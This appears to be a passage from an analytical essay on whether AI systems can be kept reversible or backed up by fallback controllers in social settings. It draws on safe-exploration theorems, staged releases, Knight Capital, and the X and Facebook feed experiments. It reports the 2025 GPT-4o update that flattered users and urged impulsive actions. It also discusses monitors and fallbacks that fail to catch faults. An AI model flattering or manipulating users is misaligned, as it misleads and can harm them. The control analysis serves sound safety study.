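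Finally, the backup must still work after everything the advanced controller has done. Rittel and Webber argue that every attempted solution has lasting effects. Planners can't, for example, build a freeway to see how it works and then easily remove it. A city has no saved original to restore, unlike the list in the sorting program described earlier. They add that each attempt to reverse a decision creates more wicked problems. Switching to a backup would be such an attempt, so it could change the conditions in which the backup has to work.

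Rittel and Webber support these claims with reasoning and examples rather than measurements, and they were criticising planners who look for the right answer. For uniqueness to rule out Simplex switching, the unlisted differences must be so large that any bound wide enough to cover them leaves no states from which the backup can recover the system. That is plausible for poverty or crime, but less so for a vaccine supply chain, where one organisation can count the stock and knows roughly how fast people will use it.

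### Four claims that sceptics run together

The statement that a society has no recoverable set can mean any of four things, and different evidence bears on each.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Undefined: people have not agreed on a constraint set | Groups want limits that give different answers about which states are recoverable | The answer is the same under every group's limits |
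| Empty: no state can stay inside the limits, whatever anyone does | Calculations find no such state, even after reasonable changes to the model | A known policy can hold at least one state inside the limits |
| Unknown: the set exists, but nobody can tell which states belong to it | Models that fit the past equally well disagree about which states are recoverable | A backup repeatedly brings the system back from near the limits, as its designers predicted |
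| Out of reach: the set exists, but nobody has the power to steer back into it | Institutions use all their powers and the system still moves away | Institutions have brought the system back in the time available |

The four claims can't all be true of the same system, because an undefined set can't be empty, and an empty set can't be hard to find or reach.

Designers can sometimes define the set in practice even when people disagree over limits. If one group wants a carbon limit of 450 parts per million and another wants 550, every state that is recoverable under the stricter limit is also recoverable under the looser one, so designers can use the stricter limit. Disputes are harder to resolve when groups want to protect different things. Designers could impose all their limits at once, but there may be no state that satisfies them all.

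The claim that a system has no recoverable set is strong because it covers every state the system could be in. The Easter Island model has an empty set under the higher limits, but calculations more often show only that some states lie outside the set. *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (2021) computes the viability kernel for a lake and a neighbouring farm. The kernel excludes some states but is not empty.

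*On our rapidly shrinking capacity to comply with the planetary boundaries* (Mathias, Anderies and Janssen, 2017) reports a similar result for the whole world. It used DICE, a standard model of the economy and the climate, to look for policies that would return carbon dioxide to 350 parts per million in 2100. Starting from the world of 2010, it found none, even after tripling the speed at which governments could step up emission cuts. Some policies succeeded when the model allowed people to take more carbon out of the air than they emitted. The first result therefore depended on how strong a backup governments had.

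Mathias and colleagues also show how a lack of power can make a state unrecoverable. From 2010, governments in their model could still keep carbon dioxide below 550 parts per million until 2100. But if they could raise the rate of emission cuts by no more than a fifth every five years, they had to start with an immediate cut of about 33 percent. If they postponed effective policies until after 2035, they crossed the limit whatever they did. The model assumes that a single government chooses policy for the whole world. Real governments have to agree with one another, so they probably have fewer recoverable states than the model suggests.

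*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) gives the example of a robot that is certain to have a way back but doesn't know which route it is. The robot can travel from its starting point to a place B, and it has two maps that are equally likely to be right. One map shows the way back by an upper route and the other by a lower route, so whichever route the robot chooses in advance has only a 50 percent chance of working. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore call a plan safe only if a single return plan, chosen without knowing which map is right, succeeds with a required probability.

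They prove that deciding whether any safe plan exists is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it quickly in every case. Their practical method is faster and accepts only safe plans, but it may miss some. They also show that a list of safe states is sometimes not enough. If each visit to a place carries a small risk, a hundred visits may be too dangerous even when one is acceptable, so safety depends on the whole plan. Designers could include the risk already taken in the state, as they do with a spacecraft's fuel, but that makes the set harder to compute.

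To defeat a Simplex proof, a sceptic needs to claim only that the recoverable set is unknown, because the monitor needs a known set to distinguish recoverable states from unrecoverable ones. The sceptic doesn't have to settle what a society should value or prove that rescue is impossible. But the sceptic has to make the claim separately for each domain, since a well-tested backup for an electricity grid would refute it for the grid but not for a national economy.

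### Learning when some mistakes are permanent

An AI system might try to find the recoverable set by experience. Most mathematical guarantees for learning agents assume that this is safe. According to Moldovan and Abbeel, these guarantees rely on ergodicity, the property that an agent can eventually get from any state to any other, or informally that "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". They add that ergodicity rarely holds in interesting practical problems. For instance, a robot helicopter can't recover on its own from a crash.

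*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) shows why the assumption matters with a simple example. An agent has two actions. One earns a reward of 1 each time, and the other leads to a trap, a state where the reward is 0 forever. In a second environment the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can't find out without risking the trap, so every algorithm does badly in at least one of them. Kosoy also points out that algorithms with good guarantees for sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep exploring.

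*REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) found the same problem when it made a task gradually less reversible. Every method that had to learn without resets increasingly ended up in a trap, including methods designed to learn a recovery policy or undo their actions. Methods that were reset after each attempt kept learning steadily. The learned recovery policies worked when errors were easy to reverse, but failed where the trap pulled harder than the agent could push.

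Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, drop the assumption that every mistake is recoverable and give the agent a mentor instead. When the agent asks, the mentor shows what it would do in the present situation. Let μₜ be the chance of avoiding catastrophe at step t if none has happened before. The chance of avoiding it throughout is the product of these numbers, and the agent's regret is the mentor's product minus its own:

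R = ∏ μₜ(mentor) − ∏ μₜ(agent)

The paper's first theorem shows that if the agent asks for help more and more rarely as the number of steps grows, its worst-case expected regret approaches 1. This means the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe where the mentor would be certain to avoid one.

The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, each with one safe action and one slightly dangerous action, so that an agent learns nothing about one section from advice about another. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million decisions and 1,000 questions to the mentor, and that the wrong action causes a catastrophe once in 40,000 times on average. The agent then has no advice about at least 9,000 sections. If it guesses in those sections, it makes about 450,000 wrong choices, and its chance of avoiding a catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

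The second theorem shows that if the mentor's way of choosing belongs to a class of rules that an agent could learn in an ordinary setting without catastrophes, then an algorithm exists whose regret approaches zero, as does how often it asks the mentor for help. The algorithm mostly follows a standard learning method, but asks for help whenever a situation is too far from those it has asked about before.

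*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to agents that must also earn rewards in a world their actions can change permanently. It measures regret against a mentor who starts from the same state, so regret includes the reward lost by falling into a trap, even if the agent then does as well as possible there. Over T steps, total regret and the number of questions each grow at most in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of quantities that describe a situation. Leaving constants aside, the bound for a million steps is about 32,000 questions when n is 1 and about 530,000 when n is 10. For a society described by hundreds of quantities, the bound would allow the agent to ask at almost every step.

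The mentor must be available whenever the agent meets something unfamiliar, and it must answer before the agent acts. It must also be safe itself, because the theorems guarantee only that the agent will do nearly as well as the mentor. Kosoy's version requires an advisor who never enters a trap and has at least a small chance of choosing the best action. In their 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid an application altogether if it has no mentor who is almost always safe.

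Both papers by Plaut and colleagues also assume that an action that is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. The agent doesn't need to know exactly how to describe situations, but it must recognise unfamiliar ones perfectly, which Plaut and colleagues acknowledge is still an open problem. Rittel and Webber's claim that every social problem is essentially unique amounts to denying that safety carries over between similar situations. If they are right, a mentor's advice about one banking crisis may not help in the next, however alike the two look. Plaut and colleagues prove that without the similarity assumption, no guarantee is possible even when the mentor's rule is learnable.

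These results only partly support the claim that the set is unknown. The negative theorem concerns the worst case and doesn't show that any actual society resembles it. The agents also start with no knowledge of their surroundings, whereas a Simplex designer starts with a model and computes the recoverable set before the system runs. The theorems rule out discovering a society's recoverable set by trial and error without help from someone who already knows which actions are safe, and for many social questions it is doubtful that anyone knows this.

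### Recovery in hindsight

One objection to the sceptical argument is that societies do recover from wars, financial crashes and failed policies. West Germany was a prosperous democracy within a few decades of 1945, and the United States repealed Prohibition after thirteen years. If social systems were as fragile as the argument implies, such recoveries should be rare.

Part of the sceptic's answer is that "recover" has two meanings. A Simplex backup must keep the system inside the constraint set throughout the recovery. A country that loses millions of people and later rebuilds has recovered in the ordinary sense, but it has still broken any reasonable safety limit, even if its output eventually exceeds the old level.

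The sceptic can add that a system may recover even though its recovery was not guaranteed in advance. If Moldovan and Abbeel's robot guesses the right route home, it recovers, but it still took a 50 percent risk. Past recoveries are also weaker evidence of low risk than they seem, because thirty in a row without a failure are still consistent, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a failure rate of almost 10 percent. That calculation assumes that the thirty cases were comparable and that nobody left out societies that disappeared, such as the Norse settlements in Greenland.

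History still counts against the stronger sceptical claims, because people have sometimes found a way back from very bad states and had the power to take it. But they often improvise it. West Germany's recovery involved a new currency, a new constitution and American aid, none of which anyone had prepared as a backup before the war. Simplex switching needs a way back that designers have specified and tested beforehand, which a society can lack even if it improvises well.

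It would be unreasonable for a sceptic to demand certainty, because that standard would also rule out Auto GCAS, which can prevent only 98 percent of the crashes it is meant for. The more serious difficulty is that nobody can put a country through the same crisis many times to see how often the backup works, whereas engineers can estimate such a percentage by testing the same maneuver repeatedly.

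## The case for limiting AI actions to what can be undone

Supporters of a third view accept that nobody can test a backup on a whole country in advance, and they propose restricting the AI system instead. They don't expect to find a recoverable set in society, so they want to maintain one by allowing the AI system only actions that people can still reverse after discovering a mistake. The sorting program described earlier works this way because it keeps the original list.

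### Collingridge's dilemma

The classic source for this view is *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by David Collingridge, a British historian of science. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries, laws and habits have grown up around it, making change slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that people know little early on because young technologies are still changing and their effects show only after people have built them into products and used them widely. One of Collingridge's examples was the car. In the 1900s, a British royal commission thought the car's most serious problem was the dust from untarred roads.

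Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would help and advised people to choose options that are easy to correct. A decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does only minor damage that they can soon repair. The advice also means keeping alternatives going even when one option looks best. That costs money, but it preserves what economists call option value, the benefit of being able to choose later.

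For an AI system, this advice can become a test to apply before each action. Let D be the detection delay, here the time from the mistake to the alarm. Let U be the time people need to reverse the action after the alarm, and W the time for which reversal stays possible. People can correct the action only if

W > D + U

Suppose a bank lets customers recall a transfer for three days. The bank can correct errors it notices overnight, but if errors are found only in a monthly statement, the same transfer is irreversible in practice.

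Limiting an AI to actions that can be undone requires less of designers than a Simplex proof does, because they don't have to predict how a society would behave for years under a backup controller. They still have to know W, the period in which an action can be undone. W also depends on society, because it ends once people have acted on what the system did in ways that nobody can reverse.

### Ways to keep actions reversible

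In a staged release, a company first gives a new system to a small, randomly chosen group of users. A comparable group keeps the old system, and after a set time the company compares the two groups. If the first group is doing no worse, the company enlarges it and repeats the comparison. The second group shows what would have happened without the new system, so if complaints rise by 10 percent in both groups, the new system is probably not the cause.

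Suppose a company releases a faulty update to 1 percent of its million users, then 10 percent, then everyone, and its alarm needs two weeks of use to detect a fault. If each stage lasts two weeks, the company has three chances to stop. The update has reached 10,000 people by the first chance, 100,000 by the second, and a million by the third, so each missed alarm multiplies the number exposed by ten.

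Shorter stages remove the early chances. The table assumes the fault is present from the first day and the company stops as soon as the alarm sounds.

| Length of each early stage | Release has reached | People exposed | Total days of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 1 percent | 10,000 | 140,000 |
| One week | 10 percent | 100,000 | 770,000 |
| Three days | Everyone | 1,000,000 | 8.33 million |
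| No early stages | Everyone | 1,000,000 | 14 million |

With three-day stages, the fault reaches as many people as it would with no stages at all, although for a shorter time.

Even a slow release can miss rare harms. If the update seriously harms one user in 50,000 over two weeks, the chance of at least one case among the first 10,000 users is about 18 percent. Among 100,000 users it is about 86 percent, and a full release would produce about 20 cases. To limit the damage from faults that no alarm is designed to detect, a company or regulator can also cap the number of people, transactions or dollars that a system may affect before somebody reviews it.

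A permission with an expiry date ends unless someone renews it, so those who want to continue have to justify doing so. But renewal can become routine, or the permission can become permanent. Sixteen surveillance provisions of the US Patriot Act of 2001 were due to expire after about four years, and Congress later made 14 permanent.

Designers can keep an undo log for AI agents that work with files, accounts and messages. Before each action, a program that the agent can't alter saves the current state or records a step that would reverse the action. To undo a task, the program works backwards from the latest entry, because later actions may depend on earlier ones. If an action can't be reversed, such as sending an email, the program can delay it for an hour or ask a person to approve it.

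Some entries in such a log only compensate for an action without reversing all its effects. A refund returns the money for a mistaken purchase, but the customer has still gone without the right product for a week. Undoing an action can also erase changes other people have made since. If an agent changes a price and a colleague corrects it the next day, restoring the saved price erases the correction.

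Waiting periods apply the same idea to the development of AI. If a new model helps build its successor, it may pass on a flaw before anyone notices it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation that includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models build better versions of themselves without human guidance. Anthropic, the AI company Amodei heads, has adopted a first version of such a limit. It will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using that model in research to make future models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

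A 14-day wait would cover the two-week alarm in the example above but leave no time to act on it. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the wait could grow. The newsletter article *AI* (Parekh, 2026) contrasts the 14 days with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law.

Delaying a model's release is useful only if someone uses the time to look for flaws, and some flaws appear only when many people use the model. Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures can keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause keeps exposure low, but the company learns less about the effects of wide use.

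### GPT-4o, reversed and withdrawn

On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the update reached everyone on Friday. The new version flattered users, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that it also fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

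Before the full release, OpenAI had tried the update on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. But the trial relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings and how much people used the model, and a flattering model can do well on those. The company had also trained the update partly on such ratings. No test before release measured flattery. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the trial results and released the update. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A company can therefore follow every step of a staged release correctly and still miss a fault if it compares the groups on the wrong measure.

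ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI could restore the software in a day, but it couldn't reverse what people had done on the model's advice that weekend.

Withdrawing GPT-4o altogether proved much harder. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI made its new model, GPT-5, the default and removed GPT-4o for most users, then brought it back within days after users protested. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a user who credited GPT-4o with help through anxiety and depression. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from nine days of the protest. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model, for example as a companion, and 13 percent described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Many users also objected that OpenAI had given them no choice.

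In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT a second time, with about two weeks' notice. OpenAI (2026) explained that newer models by then had the improvements users had asked for, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. It retired the model on February 13. Small (2026) reports that more than 21,000 people signed a petition to save it.

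*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o between August 2025 and March 2026, and found the most activity around the model's retirement in February. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37 percent mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, and 28 percent mentioned the lack of an equivalent replacement. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) that the campaign was still going in October, when one supporter asked OpenAI to publish the trained model so that people could keep it.

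These posts come from a small and committed group, with 6,270 accounts for Wu and 381 for Lai, so they show that such attachments exist but not how common they are.

OpenAI reversed the April update after only a few days of use, whereas GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days when GPT-5 replaced it. In August OpenAI could restore GPT-4o, but it could not undo users' attachment to it. Engineers call this dependence on the past hysteresis. Restoring the model also gave the remaining users six more months to rely on it, so an easy reversal may have made the next withdrawal harder.

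*The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a study of the August change, recommends gradual rollouts, clear retirement dates and a short period in which both models are available. OpenAI's second attempt came close to following these recommendations. Most people had moved to newer models by the end, but the protest from those who had not was larger than before, at least by the number of posts.

### Knight Capital's return to old code

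Going back to an earlier version can itself do damage if the system around it has changed. This happened on August 1, 2012, to Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, when a software error cost it more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order against the firm, reconstructs the events.

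Knight's order router had an old function called Power Peg, which the firm stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg filled a customer's order by sending smaller orders to the market, and it used a counter to determine when the customer's order was complete and it should stop. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg. If anything activated the function after that, it would keep sending orders after the customer's order was complete.

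In July 2012, Knight Capital installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange program opening on August 1. The code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, and it reused the order flag that had once activated that function. Knight installed the code on a few servers at a time over several days. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked. This was a kind of staged release, but it tested very little because the orders the code was written for didn't arrive until the program opened.

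On August 1, seven servers handled those orders correctly while the eighth flooded the market with trades. Knight's staff tried to find the cause while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. New orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. The SEC found that removing the code had worsened the problem, but did not specify in its order how much of the loss that step caused.

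From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails about a Power Peg error, but the emails weren't designed as alarms and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. The firm also lacked clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Disconnecting it would have stopped the orders, whatever their cause.

Knight's staff assumed that removing the latest change would bring back a working system. But Power Peg had lost its counter, and the flag that activated it now had another use. To rely on an old version as a backup, a company has to test it with the current system, and again after each change. The same goes for an office that plans to return to paper files if its AI system fails. It may still have the forms, but it also needs people who know how to use them and other offices that still accept them.

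### Effects that appear only at full scale

A staged release assumes that what happens to 1 percent of users shows what will happen to all of them. Suppose an AI adviser has a million users who each keep $5,000 at the same bank, and it recommends that they move their savings elsewhere. The bank can pay out $1 billion at short notice. Users withdraw $50 million at the 1 percent stage and $500 million at the 10 percent stage. The bank pays everyone, so neither test reveals a problem. At full release, users try to withdraw $5 billion, and the bank runs out of cash.

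A control group without access to the adviser wouldn't reveal the cause, because its members have money in the same bank as the adviser's users. Both groups lose when the bank fails, so comparing them could show little difference even though the harm is enormous.

Companies can partly solve this by releasing a system to everyone in one town before moving on to the next. Effects on local traffic or rents then appear while most of the country is still unaffected. This doesn't work for a national bank, because its failure can't be confined to one town. A cap of 200,000 users would protect the bank in this example, but whoever sets the cap has to know how much cash the bank has and that withdrawals are the danger. Collingridge thought people lack this knowledge early on.

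### Small steps that add up

A series of actions may be irreversible even if each one could be reversed on its own. Suppose an office has 100 trained clerks, and each month it hands the work of two of them to an AI system and those two leave. Each remaining clerk can train one new clerk in six months, and the office can survive for six months without its full staff. After 25 months it has 50 clerks, who could train 50 more in time. After 26 months it has 48, who could bring the total only to 96. The office could still reverse the 26th step by training two clerks, but it could no longer get back to 100 in time.

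An undo log that checks each step separately would pass all 26. Designers can fix this by counting the trained clerks as part of the state, as spacecraft designers do with fuel, and stopping at 50. This works if designers know which quantity to count. OpenAI's April update shows how they can miss it. The company combined several training changes that had each looked beneficial alone, and its early assessment was that together they may have led the model to flatter users.

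### Competitors who do not wait

All these methods take time, which competitors may use to get ahead. Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Lotz reports that Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A long wait before each model can help with research would take more time. A company that trained four such models a year and waited 90 days each time would be unable to use its newest model for that research on 360 days of the year.

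Waiting may also fail to protect the users it is meant for. In the earlier example, 990,000 people are still waiting after the first stage. If 5 percent of them move to a competitor that releases its system to everyone at once, 49,500 people will be using a system that nobody has tested in stages, almost five times the number in the careful company's first group. Even if each company keeps its own actions reversible, the industry as a whole can change society in ways that nobody can undo.

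Amodei regards a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He relies instead on legislation, coordination with China and a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy one another's good practices to attract staff and customers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic leads by example while also racing to build superintelligence, and so encourages competitors to join both races. A law avoids part of this problem because it imposes the same wait on every company it covers, but companies in other countries can still go ahead unless their governments agree to similar limits.

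## Does switching an AI system off restore what was there before?

The three views differ first on what happens when somebody turns an AI system off. People who want to limit AI systems to reversible actions rely on the earlier state coming back. Sceptics expect that it often won't, much as users stayed attached to GPT-4o after its withdrawal. Defenders of a recoverable set don't strictly need the earlier state, so they can accept a lasting change if their model accounts for it. A lasting change that the model omits can weaken the backup long before anyone uses it.

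### A small model of hysteresis

Hysteresis, in which removing a cause doesn't bring back the earlier state, can arise from a very simple rule. Suppose an AI service books medical appointments and gives patients a discount b for using it. Clinics offer the service more appointments as more patients use it, so it also becomes more attractive as x, the share of patients already using it, grows. Each patient uses the service when

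b + 0.6x > 0.5

where 0.5 stands for the trouble of using it.

| Step | Discount b | Share x already using it | b + 0.6x | What patients do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discount | 0 | 0 | 0 | Nobody joins |
| Discount introduced | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | Everyone joins |
| Discount withdrawn | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | Everyone stays |
| Charge introduced | −0.1 | 1 | 0.5 | Everyone leaves |

The discount brings in all the patients, and they all stay when it is withdrawn. They leave only when b falls to −0.1, meaning they have to pay extra to use the service. With no discount and no extra charge, the service can be either empty or full, depending on what happened earlier.

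The size of this effect depends on the weight given to other people's use, which is 0.6 here. If the weight were 0.3, patients would still join once the discount passed 0.5, but they would leave when it fell to 0.2, so withdrawing it would restore the earlier state. Because patients join at the same point with either weight, a company can't tell from watching them join whether they will leave again, and has to withdraw the discount to find out.

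A system with hysteresis can still have a recoverable set. Suppose that no more than 90 percent of patients may use the service, because clinics would otherwise close their telephone lines, and that the backup withdraws the discount. This works as long as no more than five-sixths of patients, about 83 percent, have joined. At 85 percent, use is still within the limit, but it will climb to 100 percent even without the discount. A backup that could also impose a charge of 0.04 would work at any level of use up to 90 percent. The designers must therefore either switch earlier or use a stronger backup, and they need to know the weight to choose between them.

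### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Few experiments on real people test both switching a system on and switching it off. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports one that does. In 2023, users of the social network X could choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from accounts they followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed, the default, reordered those posts, hid some and added others from accounts they didn't follow.

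The researchers recruited active users in the United States, of whom 76 percent were using the algorithmic feed and 24 percent the chronological one. They randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to keep to it for about seven weeks that summer. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people. Within each starting group, the researchers compared people assigned to switch feeds with those assigned to keep the same one.

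| Answer or behaviour at the end | Stayed on chronological | Moved to algorithm | Stayed on algorithm | Moved to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave priority to issues important to Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Found the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Did not view Ukraine's president positively | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
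| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Random assignment makes the first two columns comparable with each other, and the last two as well. Comparing across the two pairs is riskier because people had chosen their own starting feed. Even so, the three groups that had used the algorithmic feed look much alike, while the group that stayed on the chronological feed looks different.

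Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95 percent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21), about enough to move someone from the 50th to the 55th percentile. The estimated effect of switching it off was 0.02 standard deviations, also in the conservative direction but indistinguishable from zero.

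The first starting group had 1,206 people and the second had 3,759. The null result comes from the second, larger group, so a small sample can't explain it. Judging by the published p-value, the true effect of switching off was probably between −0.03 and 0.06. A full reversal would have been −0.12.

The accounts that people followed help explain the difference. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed about 20 percent more conservative posts, 27 percent more posts by political activists, and 58 percent fewer posts by news organisations. People who switched to the algorithm began to follow more conservative activists. People who switched from the algorithm to the chronological feed did not significantly change the kinds of accounts they followed, so posts from accounts they had followed earlier kept appearing.

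This matters for Simplex switching because the chronological feed is the fallback. The researchers recorded that feed at the end of the study for people who had started on it. It held 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts for those who had spent seven weeks with the algorithm than for those who had not. The algorithm, which is the advanced controller here, had in effect changed the fallback, and this breaks the last of the five requirements of the Simplex proof. The sample is small, because only 599 participants across all the groups let the researchers record their feeds at the end.

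The experiment does not quite demonstrate hysteresis, because the researchers did not switch the algorithm on and then off for the same people. They measured the effect of switching it on in people who had chosen the chronological feed, and the effect of switching it off in people who mostly had the default algorithmic feed. The first group was slightly older and better educated and used X more often. Adjusting for such differences left the results unchanged, but people who change a default may also react more strongly to a new feed. The algorithm may also never have affected the default users' opinions much, in which case switching it off had little to reverse.

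Neither switch had a significant effect on which party people supported or on affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel about their own party and the other one. The changes in opinion came mainly from Republicans and independents. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the sociologist Celia Díaz Catalán notes that nobody knows whether the effect lasts, grows or fades. To find out, researchers would have to put some people on the algorithm for several weeks, take them off it and keep surveying them.

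### What the fallback feed showed on Facebook

An earlier study, *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), tested only the effect of switching the feed algorithm off. Working with Meta during the 2020 US election, the researchers gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the usual one for three months. This did not significantly change polarization, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

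The algorithm may have had a political effect that switching it off didn't reverse. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that users had already followed the accounts it promoted and kept seeing them after it was switched off. Malhotra, quoted in Stanford Graduate School of Business' *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization*, thinks people may overstate social media's role in increasing polarization, but adds that it could still have created some in the past. An experiment that begins after people have used social media for years can't determine whether it did.

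The chronological feed showed people on both platforms more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw more from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Iyer (2023) reports in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that the share of content from untrustworthy sources on Facebook rose by more than two-thirds, while uncivil content fell by almost half. A monitor that checked only for incivility would have rated this fallback an improvement and missed the increase in content from untrustworthy sources.

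People's use of the platforms responded much faster than their opinions. UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* reports that participants who kept the algorithm spent 73 percent more time per day than the average US user. Those with the chronological feed spent 37 percent more than average, or about a fifth less time than the group that kept the algorithm. Iyer reports that people with the chronological feed spent more time on TikTok and YouTube, which have their own recommendation algorithms, so switching off one algorithm sent some people to others.

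The algorithm in the comparison was also unusual, because Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed during the experiment to limit false claims of voter fraud after the election (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024, *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*). In their data, the share of news views that went to untrustworthy sources fell by around 24 percent. If the emergency changes caused that whole drop and applied throughout the experiment, the chronological feed would have carried only about 29 percent more untrustworthy content than Facebook's normal algorithm, not 69 percent more. The real figure is probably between the two, because the emergency changes came partway through and the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently.

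A fallback can also disappear for reasons unrelated to what the AI system did. *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026), another study from the Meta project, cut people's exposure to untrustworthy sources by about 70 percent and found no measurable effect on attitudes. Meta ended outside fact-checking in the United States in April 2025, and UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) quotes the researchers acknowledging that the intervention "is no longer possible" there.

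### Polarization that does not reverse

Neither feed experiment moved polarization in either direction. One possible reason is that polarization, once high, sustains itself. Macy, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Polarization and tipping points*, explored this idea in a computer simulation. It has 100 simulated legislators in two equal parties, each with a position on ten issues. At the start, positions are random and have nothing to do with party. At each step one legislator meets another and moves closer to the other's positions if the two are similar enough, or further away if they are not. The distance between them is

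D = β × (party difference) + (1 − β) × (disagreement on issues)

Both differences run from 0 to 1, and β is the weight of party identity. A second setting, intolerance, determines how much distance a legislator accepts before moving away.

As Macy and colleagues raise β, the weight of party identity, polarization stays low and then jumps. When they lower β again, polarization stays high even at values well below the one where it jumped. It eventually collapses if intolerance is low, but with moderate intolerance it never does, even if party identity stops mattering altogether. This is probably because, once party identity has sorted the legislators into camps, their disagreements keep them there. In the formula, two opponents who disagree completely on every issue are at a distance of 1 whatever the value of β, so reducing the weight of party doesn't bring them any closer.

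Macy and colleagues also tried to reunite the parties by adding a shared threat, such as a pandemic, as a new issue on which everyone agrees. This almost always worked when the threat mattered enough and almost never when it mattered too little. In between, two runs with identical settings could end differently, one in recovery and the other in lasting division. A backup of known strength could therefore work in one crisis and fail in the next, even if the designers had every setting right.

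Macy and colleagues describe their simulation as theoretical, not as a tool for prediction. It leaves out voters, lobbyists and the rules of any real legislature. It also assumes that people move away from those they disagree with, and much of the result follows from that assumption. *Modeling the emergence of affective polarization in the social media society* (Törnberg, Andersson and colleagues, 2021) also finds hysteresis in a simulation. Together, the models make irreversible polarization a credible possibility, but they can't show that any country has reached it.

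Experiments on real people give some reason to doubt that polarization is fixed. Gauthier and colleagues mention a 2018 study in which people became less polarized after deactivating their Facebook accounts. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a language model to rerank posts expressing partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes in the feeds of 1,256 X users. Moving these posts up or down changed affective polarization within ten days.

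Both interventions were stronger than a chronological feed. Deactivation removes the accounts a person follows as well as the algorithm, and reranking acts directly on hostile posts. In the appointment model, they correspond to imposing a charge, whereas a chronological feed only withdraws the discount. Although polarization fell, neither experiment could measure whether it returned to its earlier level. Deactivation is also less dependable than the 2018 result suggests. When researchers repeated it for six weeks before the 2020 election, it reduced reported support for Trump, but the effect missed the significance threshold they had set in advance.

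### Whether people keep the skills they need to take over

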